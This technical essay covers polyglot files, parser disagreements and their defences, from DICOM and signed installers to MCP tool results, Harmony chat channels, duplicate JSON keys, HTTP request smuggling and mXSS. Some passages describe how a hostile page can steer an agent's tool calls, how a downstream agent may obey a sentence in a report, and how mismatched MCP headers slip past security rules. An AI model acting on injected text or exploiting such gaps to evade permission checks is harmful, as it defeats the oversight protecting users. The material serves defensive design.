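DICOM, the standard for storing and exchanging medical images, was designed to allow polyglots. Every DICOM file starts with a 128-byte preamble that the standard leaves free so that other software can open the same file. According to GCVE (2019), a vulnerability database, some microscope slide imaging systems use the preamble to produce files that are both DICOM and TIFF, a common image format.

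In 2019 Markel Picado Ortiz of the security firm Cylera showed that the preamble could instead hold the start of a Windows program. CISA's *DICOM Standard in Medical Devices*, a US government alert, warned that the file could work as a program while the scan stayed readable. Viewing the scan does not run the program. DICOM (2019) pointed out that someone must persuade a user to run it, or a second attacker who knows about it must start it.

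The standards body first advised hospitals to scan DICOM files for viruses and to prevent programs from running on systems that import discs. It then changed the standard. DICOM's *Part 10 Format security considerations* (2019), which became final in January 2020, suggests that software check whether the preamble is all zeros, starts with the signature of a recognised second format such as TIFF, or holds other content known to be safe. Software may also clear the preamble regardless of its contents, but the file will then no longer open in programs that rely on the second format.

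This list reverses Adobe's by naming the permitted beginnings, which is possible because only a few are legitimate. It therefore does not go out of date whenever someone invents a format. But none of the checks is compulsory, and a manufacturer only has to state which ones its product performs. DICOM (2024) still describes them as something that "may be appropriate", and according to the GCVE record, updated in June 2026, current implementations still have the flaw.

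### Polyglots in real attacks

The four cases began with researchers' demonstrations, whereas Koch and colleagues looked for polyglots that criminals and spies had used. Between November 2022 and January 2023 they searched public reports of attacks and found 30 sample files and 15 attack chains (sequences of steps that lead to a compromised machine). The true number is certainly higher, because many reports describe a polyglot without using the word and many attacks are never publicly reported. Images were the most common disguise.

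Some of these files got past digital signatures. A software maker signs an installer so that Windows can tell whether anyone has altered it. Because of a flaw in Windows, attackers could add a Java archive to the end of a signed installer without invalidating the signature. Microsoft left the flaw unpatched for at least two years.

A digital signature can cover every byte of a file without determining which format the file will be opened in. Koch and colleagues describe a demonstration by the researcher Dan-Sabin Popescu in which a customer signs a PDF that authorises a bank transfer. The same file is also a TIFF image of the form, with a larger sum. The fraudster changes only the file's extension, which leaves the signature valid but causes the bank's computer to open the image instead of the PDF.

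### Training a detector

Koch and colleagues cite an earlier test in which four leading commercial security products detected none of 199 malicious polyglots that were both JPEG images and Java archives. The products probably checked each file only as an image.

To build a better detector, Koch and colleagues wrote a tool that combines harmless files in the ways found in real attacks. They decided not to release the tool. They scored detectors by F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged files that are polyglots) and recall (the share of polyglots that are flagged). None of the existing tools scored above 93.32%. PolyConv, their neural network, works directly on a file's bytes and scored 99.20%.

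Naming every format in a file is harder. The best existing tool scored 83.74%, while a second version of PolyConv scored 99.47%. Three of the existing tools shared a weakness because they relied on the same library, which labels JavaScript and PowerShell, the Windows scripting language, only as text.

The detection scores are hard to apply to a real website because polyglots made up 213,109 of the test set's 223,084 files. If the scores cover the whole set, a program that called every file a polyglot would get an F1 score of 97.7%, higher than any of the existing tools. PolyConv's score corresponds to about 3,400 mistakes, but F1 alone does not show how many were false alarms. Nearly every file that reaches a real upload filter is ordinary, so false alarms could far outnumber correct detections even if the false-alarm rate is low.

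Koch and colleagues also warn that PolyConv may miss formats absent from its training data, which included no Microsoft Office files. It can also miss a second format hidden deep inside a very large file. Attackers may find other weaknesses, as in 2025 tests of Google's Magika, where changing a few bytes was enough to misroute a file. The 2025 version of the study, *On the Abuse and Detection of Polyglot Files*, adds generative AI services to the systems at risk, because they too accept uploads and use a file's format to decide how to handle it.

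### Re-encoding

Re-encoding removes the second format without having to detect it. A program decodes the content and writes it to a new file, so only what it decoded survives. Koch and colleagues' tool for this, ImSan, opens an image with the Python library Pillow and saves the picture to a new file without the metadata. This removes anything stored before or after the picture or in a comment.

The group ran ImSan on 392 image polyglots picked at random from its collection, inspected the results by hand, and found them all clean. With a sample of this size, the true failure rate for files of this kind could still be as high as about 0.8%. An attacker who expects re-encoding might also do better than the group's generator, a question the researchers left to future work.

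In one attack from their survey, Lazarus, a North Korean hacking group, hid a script inside the compressed image data of a PNG. A malicious Word document then converted the picture to BMP, which normally stores pixels uncompressed, and the conversion exposed the script. Re-encoding can leave a script intact because it preserves the pixels, and an attacker can choose pixels whose bytes spell out the script. A site that re-encodes uploads should therefore save them in a compressed format. Resizing them, or using compression that discards some detail, helps further because it changes the pixel values.

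The program that re-encodes also has to open hostile files. Researchers reported two vulnerabilities in Pillow in 2022, so Koch and colleagues recommend running ImSan in isolation from other systems. Images are easy to re-encode, but for formats that are hard to take apart and rebuild reliably, they recommend falling back on detection.

### Formats with no unexplained bytes

Designers of a new format can avoid much of this trouble. Koch and colleagues recommend a signature at the first byte, no optional spaces where data could hide, and readers that check padding and reserved fields for unexpected values. They also suggest giving every file a digital certificate that covers it without gaps. They do not expect older formats to adopt these rules, because doing so would break an enormous number of existing ZIP and DICOM files.

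Safetensors, a format for storing the numbers that make up a trained AI model, shows how a young format can still change. Hugging Face, a company that hosts models, created it. Until then, many models had used pickle, a Python format that can run code when someone loads the file. A safetensors file starts with the length of its header, followed by the header itself, which lists each block of numbers and its position in JSON, and then the numbers.

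In 2023 the security firm Trail of Bits audited the safetensors library for Hugging Face, EleutherAI and Stability AI. The auditors found no critical flaw that would let a file run code, but they found that missing checks allowed polyglots. The developers added the checks and clarified the specification. It now requires the listed blocks to cover all the data after the header, with the stated aim of preventing polyglots. It also forbids repeated names in the header, which rules out the kind of disagreement that Go and Django have over web addresses.

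Such a rule accounts for every byte, but a byte with a known purpose can still be harmful. For example, whoever writes the file still chooses the contents of a comment field.

### What each remedy costs

| Remedy | Cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Signature at the first byte | Some legitimate older files stop opening | A second format that can start later in the file |
| No unexplained bytes | Readers must reject files they used to accept, and later extensions are harder to add | Text in permitted comments and other free fields |
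| Re-encoding | Processing time, lost metadata and sometimes lost quality | Data hidden in the content itself, and formats too complex to rebuild |
| Detection | False alarms and regular retraining | Unfamiliar formats and very large files |
| Retiring the risky reader | Content that needs it stops working | Other readers that accept the same file |

Re-encoding is usually the best choice for a photo site, because its users care about the picture and seldom about the original bytes. A hospital archive or a store of signed contracts can't alter its files so freely, so it has to rely more on checking them.

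The Java and Flash attacks finally ended when the companies behind the plug-ins retired them. Oracle, which had bought Sun, removed the browser plug-in from Java in 2018, and Adobe stopped supporting Flash at the end of 2020. A GIFAR is still a valid image and can still be a valid Java archive, but current browsers have no plug-in to run it as an applet.

Other risky readers remain in use, including the Windows program that runs HTA files. Microsoft created the HTA format so that developers could write desktop programs with web technology. By Koch and colleagues' count of combinations, it was the format attackers most often hid in other files. The Windows program skips any data it does not understand, so it will run an HTA file hidden in many other kinds of file. An organisation that has no HTA programs of its own can block this reader without losing anything.

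## Listing the readers of an agent's output and labelling each part for them

Builders of agents can't make two readers agree if they have forgotten that one of them exists, just as an organisation can't block the Windows program that runs HTA files if it doesn't know the program is there. The first step is therefore to list the readers, and the second is to label each part of the output so that a reader can tell what the part is and whom it is for.

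### One message, seven readers

Suppose a coding agent has fixed a bug in how a shop's website handles dates. Its final message has four parts: a few sentences about the fix, a link to the test results, a command for rerunning the tests, and a JSON block that lists the changed files and gives the status as "done".

The developer of the agent was probably thinking of one reader, the user. In a typical product, all or part of the agent's message can reach at least seven readers, including the shell, which runs typed commands, the terminal, which displays the text of command-line programs, and the log store, which keeps a record of what the agent did. The table describes common behaviour, and a builder would replace each entry with what their own software does.

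| Reader | Rules it follows | Authority | What it does with the unexpected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harness | Finds tool calls in the model's format and parses their values as JSON | Everything its tools can do | Varies: it may reject a malformed call, repair it or treat it as prose |
| Shell | A command language in which spaces, quotes and some punctuation have special meanings | Everything the user's account can do | Reports an error for one command and often goes on to the next |
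| Chat window | Markdown, a light notation for links, lists and headings, and sometimes HTML | Can load images and open links | Shows it as plain text or leaves it out |
| Terminal | Prints characters and follows control codes that set colours or move the cursor | Can overwrite text already on the screen | Usually ignores codes it does not recognise |
| Human reviewer | Ordinary language and experience | Can approve or refuse an action | Asks about it, or skims past it |
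| Next agent | No fixed grammar, since it treats everything as language | Everything its own tools can do | Settles on a plausible meaning and continues |
| Log store | One record per line or per JSON object | None at first, but investigators and other programs rely on it later | May cut it short or split it into several records |

The chat window shows the link as clickable words and hides the address, whereas a plain terminal prints the address in full. The reviewer reads the prose, glances at the command and probably skips the JSON status block. Another agent, which writes the release notes, reads all four parts and may take the command as a request to run it. The shell receives the command only if the user or the harness passes it on, but then it receives every character, including any that the chat window did not display. A harness that finds tool calls by searching for JSON could treat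 the status block as a tool call.

The message also gives the task's status twice, once in the prose and once in the JSON. If two tests still fail according to the prose but the JSON status is "done", the reviewer and the harness get different results, even though neither has misread anything.

The list should record exactly what each reader receives, which often differs from what the model wrote. The human reviewer sees only what a chat window or a terminal displays, so approving a command in one is a different check from approving it in the other. Later readers, such as a search index over the logs or a model that summarises old conversations, are easy to forget. A good way to find them is to trace every copy of the model's output from the point where it enters the harness.

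### Which of the 21 pairs to examine first

Seven readers make 7 × 6 / 2 = 21 pairs that can disagree, and an eighth would add seven more. The overlap condition applies where one reader's check protects another, so the first pairs to examine are those with a checker and a reader that can do lasting damage.

In the example there are two checkers, the human reviewer and the harness, which may apply permission rules before it runs anything. The readers that can do the most damage are the harness, the shell and the next agent. That leaves five pairs:

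- reviewer and harness
- reviewer and shell
- reviewer and next agent
- harness and shell
- harness and next agent

The harness and the shell disagree if the harness checks commands against a permitted list but splits a line into commands differently from the shell. The reviewer and the next agent disagree if the reviewer approves a report as information but the agent follows a sentence in it as an instruction.

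The other 16 pairs are less urgent, but they still matter. For example, if the log store cuts a long command short, nothing goes wrong that day, but an investigator reading the log months later may reconstruct a command that never ran.

### How MCP labels a tool's result

The closest thing agents have to the web's Content-Type header is in MCP, whose specification of 28 July 2026 defines labels for tool results. An MCP client is the part of the harness that connects to a server. In the specification, MUST marks a requirement, SHOULD a recommendation and MAY an option.

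A tool's result contains a list of blocks, each with a type. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* defines five types: text, image, audio, a link to a resource, and an embedded resource. A resource is a piece of data with its own address, such as a file or a database schema.

Some blocks also carry a MIME type, in a field called mimeType. The official type definitions of the Model Context Protocol require this field for images and audio, make it optional for resources and links, and omit it from text blocks. A block labelled "text" may therefore hold prose, Markdown, HTML, a shell command or JSON, and the client must guess which unless it has another way to tell. A server can be more precise by embedding the text as a resource with its own MIME type, as one of the specification's examples does with a file of source code.

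One file can also have two labels. If a resource has an ordinary web address, the client may fetch it directly from the web, and the web server then sends its own Content-Type alongside the mimeType given in MCP. For icons, the MCP mimeType replaces the server's Content-Type only if the Content-Type is missing or generic. Model Context Protocol's *Resources* (2026) has no such rule for resources, so two clients can treat the same file as different types and both conform to the specification.

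#### Who a block is for

Any block can carry an audience annotation of "user", "assistant" or both. A server could mark the prose of a result for the user and the raw data for the model. Other annotations give the block's importance, from 0 to 1, and the date it was last changed.

The specification describes all of these as hints. A client "can" filter by audience, but a client that ignores the annotation still conforms. A server therefore can't rely on the annotation to keep private data from the model or internal details from the user.

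If the chat window obeys the annotation and hides every block marked for the assistant, the reviewer sees less than the model receives and can no longer vouch for the hidden part. A harness that asks people to approve actions should at least let them open the hidden blocks.

#### The name on the approval button

A tool has a name, which the harness uses to call it, and may have a title for people to read. Under MCP's definitions, clients display the title when a tool has both. A reviewer may then approve a call based on a friendly title while the harness calls a tool whose name is quite different. The server writes both the title and the name, and clients must treat a server's descriptions of how its tools behave as untrusted unless they trust the server.

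A tool's name can also be ambiguous. MCP recommends that tool names be unique within one server, but two servers may each offer a tool called "search". The specification advises clients to tell them apart, for example with a prefix, and warns that a server's name for itself may not be unique either. An approval prompt is clearer if it shows the tool's actual name and an identifier the harness assigned to the server. The specification also recommends showing the user the values that will go to the tool.

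### Two fields for the same result

A tool's result can carry data in two fields. The content field is required and holds a list of the blocks described above, though the list may be empty. The optional structuredContent field holds a JSON value for programs to use. Earlier versions of the Model Context Protocol allowed only a JSON object there, but under a proposal to the protocol it can now be any JSON value, such as a list or a single number.

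A tool may also declare an output schema, which describes the fields and types of its structured results. The table sorts the specification's rules by how binding they are.

| Subject | Required | Only advised or suggested | Left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIME type | Images and audio must have one | Nothing | What kind of text a text block holds |
| Audience | Nothing | Clients can filter by it | What each client shows to the user and the model |
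| Output schema | If a server declares one, its structured results must match | Clients should check that they match | Whether a tool declares one |
| Text copy of structured data | Nothing | Servers should repeat the data as JSON in a text block | What to do if the copies differ |
| The model's view | Nothing | Clients should validate results before passing them on | Whether the model gets one field or both |

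The text copy exists for older clients that support only the content field. In the specification's examples, a weather tool repeats its JSON exactly as text, but a tool that lists users puts their names and email addresses in a sentence and their ID numbers only in structuredContent. A model that sees only the text could tell the user who is on the list but could not pass an ID to another tool.

The example is odder still because the user list is a JSON list. The Model Context Protocol proposal that let structuredContent hold lists requires servers that return a list there to repeat it as JSON text if they want to work with older clients. The specification weakened this to a recommendation, which its example does not follow.

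### What clients and servers do in practice

Since the specification does not decide which field the model should see, the answer depends on the client. For *Structured Content vs Content*, a survey from June 2026, the researchers read the source code of 18 open-source projects at fixed versions. One project counts twice because its Python and .NET editions behave differently, which makes 19 rows:

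- 10 clients give the model only content.
- 4 give it structuredContent if there is any, and drop the text.
- 4 give it both.
- 1 gives it both when both are present, and structuredContent alone when content is empty.

If a server puts different data in the two fields, ten models will receive one version, four will receive the other, and five will receive both.

Even a single client can use different fields in different modes. In ordinary conversation, goose passes `content` to the model, but its code mode, in which the model writes programs that use the tools, prefers `structuredContent`. The program and the model that wrote it may therefore receive different versions of the same result. Other clients lose data in smaller ways. CrewAI passes on only the text of the first block, so anything in a second block is lost. When `content` is empty, cline, LibreChat and Roo-Code tell the model that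 there was no response, even if `structuredContent` is full. Gemini-cli instead fills the empty field from the other one.

The server half of *Structured Content vs Content* covers 22 popular servers. Three send both structured content and content, and the other 19 send only content. Of those 19, eight send JSON as text and ten send prose, Markdown or similar. The last, Supabase, declares an output schema for each of its database tools, but its own wrapper code removes the schema before it reaches the client.

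These counts don't measure market share, because the survey includes only open-source software and its makers chose servers to show different ways of handling the fields. But the source code is solid evidence that conforming programs treat the same result differently.

*What MCP clients actually do with tool results*, an earlier version of the client survey, attributes the pattern to incentives. Most clients in the survey forward only the `content` field, so server developers have to put anything meant for the model there. Once everything is in `content`, client developers have little reason to use the other field.

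#### Copies that are not quite copies

The official MCP libraries differ in whether and how they make the text copy. According to *What MCP servers actually put on the wire*, the Go library writes text that matches the structured data byte for byte if the developer has left content unset. The Python library adds line breaks and indentation. The TypeScript library makes no copy, and only checks that structuredContent is present if the tool has declared a schema. A checker therefore has to parse both fields and compare their values, because a byte-by-byte comparison would reject Python servers even when the two fields hold the same data.

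Both surveys advise servers to put a short summary in content and the full data in structuredContent. This saves a lot of space, since a client that forwards both fields would otherwise give the model the same 250-row table twice. However, programs can then no longer compare the two fields, and in ten of the 19 clients the model receives only the summary. That seems acceptable for a sales table, but if somebody will act on an exact value, such as a price, a recipient or a permission, it belongs in both fields.

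Servers also break the mandatory rules. In *Xcode 26.3 MCP server output missing `structredContent`*, a developer reports that the MCP server in Xcode, Apple's programming environment, declared an output schema but sent no structured data.

#### Results that disappeared in Cursor

The survey left out closed-source products, but a developer tested several of them. *MCP tool results containing only structuredContent are silently dropped*, a report from August 2026, concerns Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. The developer wrote a test server that put a different random marker in each field, then asked the model to repeat every marker it could see.

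When both fields were full, the model repeated only the marker from `content`. When `content` was empty and `structuredContent` was full, the model received an empty result and no error message. The outcome was the same with three different models and after a restart. The positive results are certain, because a model can't repeat a random marker it never received. The negative results are a little weaker, because a model might not mention a marker it received, though it is unlikely to leave it out every time.

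Meanwhile, Cursor's chat window displayed the whole JSON value. Anyone watching would have assumed the model had the data, and would have looked for the fault in its reasoning.

Cursor also lets users attach a program that runs after each MCP call. The program received only the `content` field and an error flag, so a filter or audit log built on it would have missed data that the chat window showed.

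The developer ran the same test on Claude Code, the Claude desktop app and the ChatGPT desktop app. All three passed structuredContent to the model and gave it priority over content when both fields were full, the opposite of what most of the surveyed open-source clients do. A filter that inspects only content would therefore check what the model reads in Cursor but not in Claude Code, and a server developer who tested only in Cursor would not notice the gap.

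Cursor's staff replied that the empty result was unintended and that they were tracking it. They suggested repeating the data as text and gave no date for a fix. The specification may not settle the wider question soon either. In May 2026, according to the same report, MCP's core maintainers deferred a proposal to clarify it.

MCP avoids a similar ambiguity when a client requests a resource. If the resource does not exist, the server must return an error rather than an empty list, which could also mean that the resource exists but is empty. MCP has no such rule for tool results, so an empty content field may mean that the tool found nothing or that the data is in the other field.

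### When a request carries a value twice

The July 2026 version also introduced copies in the other direction, in requests from clients to servers. Over the web, an MCP request is an HTTP message with a JSON body. The Model Context Protocol (2026) now requires the client to repeat the request type and the name of any tool it calls in HTTP headers. A server can also mark individual tool parameters to be copied into headers.

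The copies in the headers help the machines between client and server. Suppose a database runs in several regions and each query names one. A load balancer, which distributes requests among servers, can find the region by reading one header line. Without that line, it has to decrypt the message and parse its whole body. The Agentic AI Foundation, an industry group, presents this as a way to apply routing and security policy without inspecting the body.

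But now the load balancer reads the header and the server reads the body. The Model Context Protocol proposal behind the change describes what a malicious client could do by putting different values in the two places. The client could send a request to a less secure region while the query runs as if it were in a more secure one. It could also put another customer's identifier in the header to escape a limit on its own requests, or name a harmless operation there to get past a security rule.

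Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* requires any server that processes the body to compare it with the headers. If they differ or a required header is missing, the server must reject the request with HTTP status 400 and a HeaderMismatch error, rather than choose which copy to use.

For the comparison to work, honest software must never produce a mismatch by accident. Several smaller rules deal with this:

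- Servers should compare whole numbers as numbers, so that 42 and 42.0 count as equal.
- Servers can mark only text, true-or-false values and whole numbers for copying. The whole numbers must be small enough for JavaScript to represent exactly, because a larger one might change when a program reads it.
- HTTP ignores the difference between capital and small letters in header names, but JSON does not ignore it in field names. Two copied parameters may therefore not have header names that differ only in this way.
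- A value with characters that a header can't carry travels in an encoded form, and the server must decode it before comparing.

The load balancer has already acted by the time the server compares the values. This does little harm if the server then rejects the request, but an older server does not make the comparison. The specification therefore advises any intermediary that enforces policy to check which version of MCP the request declares, and to reject versions that do not require matching headers. Since this is only a recommendation, an operator has to make sure the gateway follows it.

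A client can also write the same false customer identifier in both places, so the copies can match and still be wrong. The proposal therefore requires the operator to check separately that the user may act for that customer.

MCP thus has a strict rule for duplicated values in requests and none for those in results. A strict rule makes sense for requests because a client copies a parameter into a header mechanically, so any discrepancy is an error or an attack. The text in a tool's result, however, may legitimately be a summary, and no simple rule can decide whether a summary is faithful.

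Someone who controls both the tool and the harness can still enforce the strict rule. They can require the text to be a full copy of structuredContent and reject any result in which the two differ, or they can accept only structuredContent and have the harness generate the text from it. The second method leaves only one value to check, and every reader gets a version of it.

### Roles and channels in chat formats

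MCP labels what tools send back, and the chat format labels the model's own output. A chat format is the notation that turns a conversation into one long text for the model to continue. Most model makers have their own. OpenAI published one called Harmony in August 2025 with its open-weight gpt-oss models, which do not work correctly without it.

Every message in Harmony has one of the five roles listed in OpenAI's guide: system for basic settings, developer for the application's instructions and tools, user for the person's input, assistant for the model's output, and tool for the results of tool calls. The roles are listed in order of priority, from system messages down to tool results. Ranking tool results last makes sense because strangers may have written their contents. No parser enforces the ranking, so whether a model follows it depends on training.

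The assistant's messages also have one of three channels:

- Final is for the answer that the user should see.
- Analysis is for the model's reasoning. OpenAI warns developers not to show it to users, because it does not meet the same safety standards as the final answer.
- Commentary is for most tool calls, and sometimes for a short preamble in which the model announces what it is about to do.

A program can act on these labels without understanding the text. The *harmony_utils* code in vLLM, an open-source program for running models, finds the model's last message labelled "final" and removes every message labelled "analysis" before it from the conversation. A fact the model wrote only in the analysis channel will therefore be gone at the next turn.

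The commentary channel is less clear because it carries both tool calls, which are for the harness, and preambles, which are for the user. Hiding the whole channel leaves the user without the preamble, while showing all of it puts raw JSON in the chat window. Calls to the developer's own functions normally go to commentary, whereas calls to OpenAI's built-in tools normally go to analysis but sometimes appear in commentary. A harness that looked for tool calls in only one channel would miss some, so it also has to check whether a message is addressed to a tool.

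#### Who writes the label

On a photo site, the server labels an uploaded picture, so the person who uploaded it can't choose the label directly. In chat formats, the application sets some labels and the model writes others. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2024), an early description of how its models should behave, explained that the application always sets a message's role, while the model may generate the recipient, such as the name of a tool. In Harmony, the model also writes the channel. An example system message from OpenAI instructs the model to include a channel in every message and to send calls to the developer's functions to the commentary channel.

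A message's role is evidence of where it came from, provided that the application sets it correctly, but its channel shows only where the model directed it. A hostile web page that has influenced the model may also have influenced its choice of channel. A harness can use the channel to decide where to display a message, but it should not skip a permission check because a tool call arrived on the expected channel.

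The labels do have one technical advantage over words in the text. Models process text in units called tokens, and according to OpenAI's description, the gpt-oss vocabulary includes tokens specifically for the Harmony format. A parser can look for these tokens instead of a phrase that might also appear in ordinary prose.

Labels can also get lost between turns. In OpenAI's hosted service, a field called phase marks an assistant message as commentary or the final answer. In its reference, OpenAI asks developers who use gpt-5.3-codex or later models to send the field back with every earlier assistant message, because dropping it can make the model perform worse. A harness that stores only the text of each message will lose the field, much as a file loses its MIME type when a browser saves it to disk.

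### Labels that readers must obey

The nosniff header protected a site only when browsers obeyed it. The wording of a label matters much less than what the reader is required to do in response.

By that standard, the audience annotation and the priority of roles are weak protection. Comparing the headers with the body is strong protection, because the server must reject a mismatch. MCP has another strong label in the resultType field, which indicates whether a result is complete or the server needs more input. According to Model Context Protocol's *Overview*, a client must treat any value it does not recognise as invalid. If an older server leaves the field out, every client must assume that the result is complete, whereas early browsers did not all handle a missing label in the same way.

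Someone who builds a harness can enforce labels themselves, whereas a website owner in 2008 had to wait for browser makers to do it. The builder writes much of the code that reads the agent's output, or at least decides what reaches each reader, so they can make a hint in the specification a firm rule inside their own product.

For the coding agent's closing message, the rules might be these:

| Part | Label | Rule in the harness |
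|---|---|---|
| Prose | Text for the user | Display it, and never search it for tool calls |
| Link | Web address for the user | Display the full address, and do not fetch it automatically |
| Command | Example for the user | Display it, and never pass it to the shell |
| JSON block | Task status, with a declared schema | Parse it, and reject the whole block if it does not match |

To run the tests itself, the agent has to make a tool call, which goes through the permission check. A command in the prose can then reach the shell only through the user, even if it looks like something to run.

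Some readers cannot receive labels. A shell takes a line of characters and a terminal takes a stream of them, with no separate field to mark a part as only an example. The harness has to act on the label before passing the output on, either by withholding the labelled part or by converting it into a form that the shell or terminal can interpret in only one way.

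## Making sure an output has only one reading before it is checked

Suppose a shop's support agent issues refunds through a tool, and the harness lets it refund up to £100 without asking anyone. The model writes a tool call that contains the "amount" field twice, first as 40 and then as 4,000. If the permission check keeps the first value and the payment program keeps the last, the check approves £40 and the customer receives £4,000. Labelling would not have prevented this, because the call had the right label and went to the right tool.

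A check protects the reader that acts on an output only if the checker and that reader extract the same structure from it. A builder can refuse any output that has two readings, parse the output once and pass on the parsed result, or use the acting reader's own parser for the check.

### Refusing a name that appears twice

The definitions of JSON have never agreed about repeated names. *JSON Lesson* (2013), a blog post by the editor of a later, stricter version of the format, compared three of them. The json.org website did not mention repeated names, the IETF's standard only recommended unique names, and the JavaScript standard had later values overwrite earlier ones. The refund call was therefore legal JSON, but only the JavaScript standard determined how much the customer would get.

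A few months later, Douglas Crockford, who had popularised JSON, wrote in *JSON Duplicate Keys* (Crockford, 2013) that in a perfect world the recommendation against repeated names would become a requirement, but that this was no longer possible. He suggested instead that a parser should reject repeated names, and that any parser that accepts them must keep only the last value.

The current IETF standard, RFC 8259, has neither rule. It still only recommends unique names, and warns that the behavior of software receiving repeated ones is "unpredictable" (quoted in *duplicate names in json*). Many programs report only the last value, and others report an error. Fótyék (2025), in *RFC Errata*, complained that even the recommendation contradicts ECMA-404, a parallel JSON standard that does not restrict names in this way. The IETF rejected the complaint the next day.

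Individual programs have also changed how they handle duplicate keys. When a JSON object repeated a key, the database MySQL used to keep the first value and discard the rest. Hatlen (2017), in *Use last-wins strategy for duplicate keys in JSON objects*, asked for it to keep the last value instead, and the developers agreed. The change made MySQL consistent with most parsers, but presumably inconsistent with any checker written to match its old behaviour.

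I-JSON, the stricter version of JSON, forbids repeated names. *The I-JSON Message Format* (Bray, 2015) counts two names as repeats if they are identical after any escapes are decoded. An escape is a code that stands for a character, so the same name can be written in more than one way. A checker that searched the raw text for a second "amount" would miss one written with an escape, so the parser itself has to reject repeats.

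I-JSON also recommends sending very large or very precise numbers as text. Otherwise one program may round a long account number that another program reads exactly.

A harness normally checks a call against a schema after parsing it. If the parser keeps only the last value for a repeated name, the first amount is already gone by then, so the schema check can't detect the repeat. Python's standard JSON parser keeps the last value by default, but a developer can give it a function that receives every name and value in an object and rejects repeats.

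### When a request gives its length twice

One HTTP connection can carry many requests in a row, so a server has to know where each one ends. A request can give the length of its body in bytes in the Content-Length header. It can instead use the Transfer-Encoding header to mark the body as a series of chunks, each with its own size, ending with a chunk of size zero. If a request uses both methods, they may give different lengths.

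Suppose a proxy checks requests for a server behind it, and the proxy takes a request's body to be 50 bytes long while the server takes it to be 30. The proxy approves all 50 bytes as part of one request. The server stops after 30 and treats the other 20 as the start of a new request, which the proxy never checked as a request. The server may also join those 20 bytes to the beginning of another user's request. Security researchers call this request smuggling.

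The IETF's *HTTP/1.1* (RFC 9112, 2022) forbids senders to include both the Transfer-Encoding and Content-Length headers in a message, but lets servers accept requests that contain both. Some early programs sent a body in chunks and added an estimated Content-Length so that the recipient could show a progress bar. The standard therefore gives Transfer-Encoding priority instead of declaring the two headers incompatible.

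| The request contains | What the standard requires |
|---|---|
| Both headers, at a server | Reject it or use Transfer-Encoding alone, and close the connection after responding either way |
| Both headers, at a proxy that forwards it | Remove Content-Length first |
| Several Content-Length values, all valid and equal | The server may treat them as one value |
| Several Content-Length values that differ, with no Transfer-Encoding | Reject it with status 400 and close the connection |
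| Transfer-Encoding that does not end with chunking | Reject it with status 400 and close the connection |

Closing the connection prevents the server from reading leftover bytes as another request if it has misjudged where the body ended. Repeated length values are harmless if they match, because the body then has only one possible length.

Nottingham (2021) told the HTTP working group that researchers seemed to have found a setup that allowed smuggling even though the software followed the rules closely. The draft standard advised that a request with both Content-Length and Transfer-Encoding headers "ought to be handled as an error". Nottingham asked whether the group could strengthen this, but the published standard still uses "ought". PortSwigger's *HTTP/1.1 must die* (2025) argues that the problem persists, partly because many servers accept the newer HTTP/2 and then convert requests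 to HTTP/1.1 for the machines behind them.

An agent's harness has no old behavior to support, so it can reject outputs with conflicting copies of the same information from the start. MCP, for example, requires servers to reject requests whose headers and body differ.

### Parsing once and passing on the result

A harness can also accept loosely written output safely if only one parser interprets it. The parser turns the model's text into values, and the permission check and the tool both use those values. In the refund example, if the parser keeps the last amount, the check receives 4,000 and rejects it. If the parser keeps the first, the check and the payment program both receive 40. The refund might still be wrong, but the amount paid is always the amount that was checked.

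The approval screen should also show the parsed values. If it shows the model's raw text, the human reviewer becomes a second parser and is likely to miss a repeated field in a long call.

This is easy when everything happens inside one program. When the tool runs elsewhere, the harness has to turn the values back into text for a second parser to read. The harness should then write new text from the parsed values instead of forwarding the model's original, much as a photo site re-encodes an upload. The HTTP rule for proxies is similar, since removing Content-Length leaves the next server only one length to find. The log can keep the original for investigators, as long as no program acts on it.

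Writing the parsed values out as new text helps only if the second parser recovers the same values the first one had. JSON is reliable if names are unique and numbers are not too large or too precise, but HTML has been much less reliable.

### HTML that changed after cleaning

Webmail shows HTML messages from strangers, so it uses a sanitizer, a program that removes scripts and other active parts. In 2013, Heiderich, Schwenk and colleagues showed in *mXSS Attacks* that browsers could change HTML that was harmless when the sanitizer passed it into HTML that ran a script.

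A browser stores a page as a tree of elements. A script can ask for part of the tree as text and insert that text somewhere else. Browsers of the time altered the text along the way, each in its own way, partly to save processing time. The problem first showed up in 2006, in an ordinary bug report about print previews. A year later, the researcher Yosuke Hasegawa realised that an attacker could write text that became active only after the browser had altered it.

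In webmail, clicking "Reply" could be enough to set off the attack, because the browser copied the message into the reply. Heiderich and colleagues found that nearly all the webmail services and all the sanitizers they examined were vulnerable. About a third of the 10,000 most popular web pages used the browser feature involved, though a page that uses it only for its own trusted content is not vulnerable. Sanitizer makers had no easy fix, because the text was still harmless when the sanitizer checked it, and rules strict enough to exclude it would have broken many sites. After the researchers reported the ways browsers altered the text, browser makers ended some of them.

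A sanitizer can also misparse HTML itself. *Parse Me, Baby, One More Time* (2024) examines sanitizers that run on a website's server and parse HTML differently from the visitor's browser. An attacker can use the difference to get a script past the sanitizer and run it in the browser.

Even two correct parsers can disagree, because the meaning of HTML depends on where in the page it goes. A table column, for instance, is valid inside a table and invalid elsewhere. *Why the Sanitizer API is just setHTML()*, a post from December 2025 by one of the people who designed a sanitizer for browsers, lists what happens when a page uses an ordinary sanitizer:

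1. The sanitizer parses the HTML without knowing where it will go.
2. It removes the unwanted elements.
3. It writes the rest out as text.
4. The browser parses that text again, now in its actual place.
5. The browser inserts the result into the page.

The parsing in step 4 can produce a different tree from the one that the sanitizer cleaned.

The designer first planned a browser function that took HTML and returned clean HTML, which would have had the same flaw. Adding the destination as a second input would have helped, but developers could still have used the returned text somewhere else. The final design therefore returns nothing. A developer calls setHTML on the element that will hold the content. The browser parses the HTML once, for that element, removes what is unsafe and inserts the remaining tree directly, so there is no cleaned text for a second parser to misread.

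According to MDN's reference page *Element*, the setHTML method always removes scripts, embedded frames and similar elements, even if the developer's settings allow them. The design makes it less likely, but still possible, that a developer will read the content back out as text and insert it elsewhere with the older method, which ends the protection.

Browser support for the Sanitizer API is still incomplete. Firefox 148, released in February 2026, was the first browser to ship the standard version, according to Mozilla's *Goodbye innerHTML, Hello setHTML*. web.dev's *New to the web platform in February* also lists Chrome 146 and Edge 146. Web Platform DX's *Sanitizer API* lists only Firefox, probably because its data predates the Chrome release. Neither source lists Safari. Lee (2025) filed a request for it, *Implement Sanitizer API*, with the developers of Safari's engine in December 2025.

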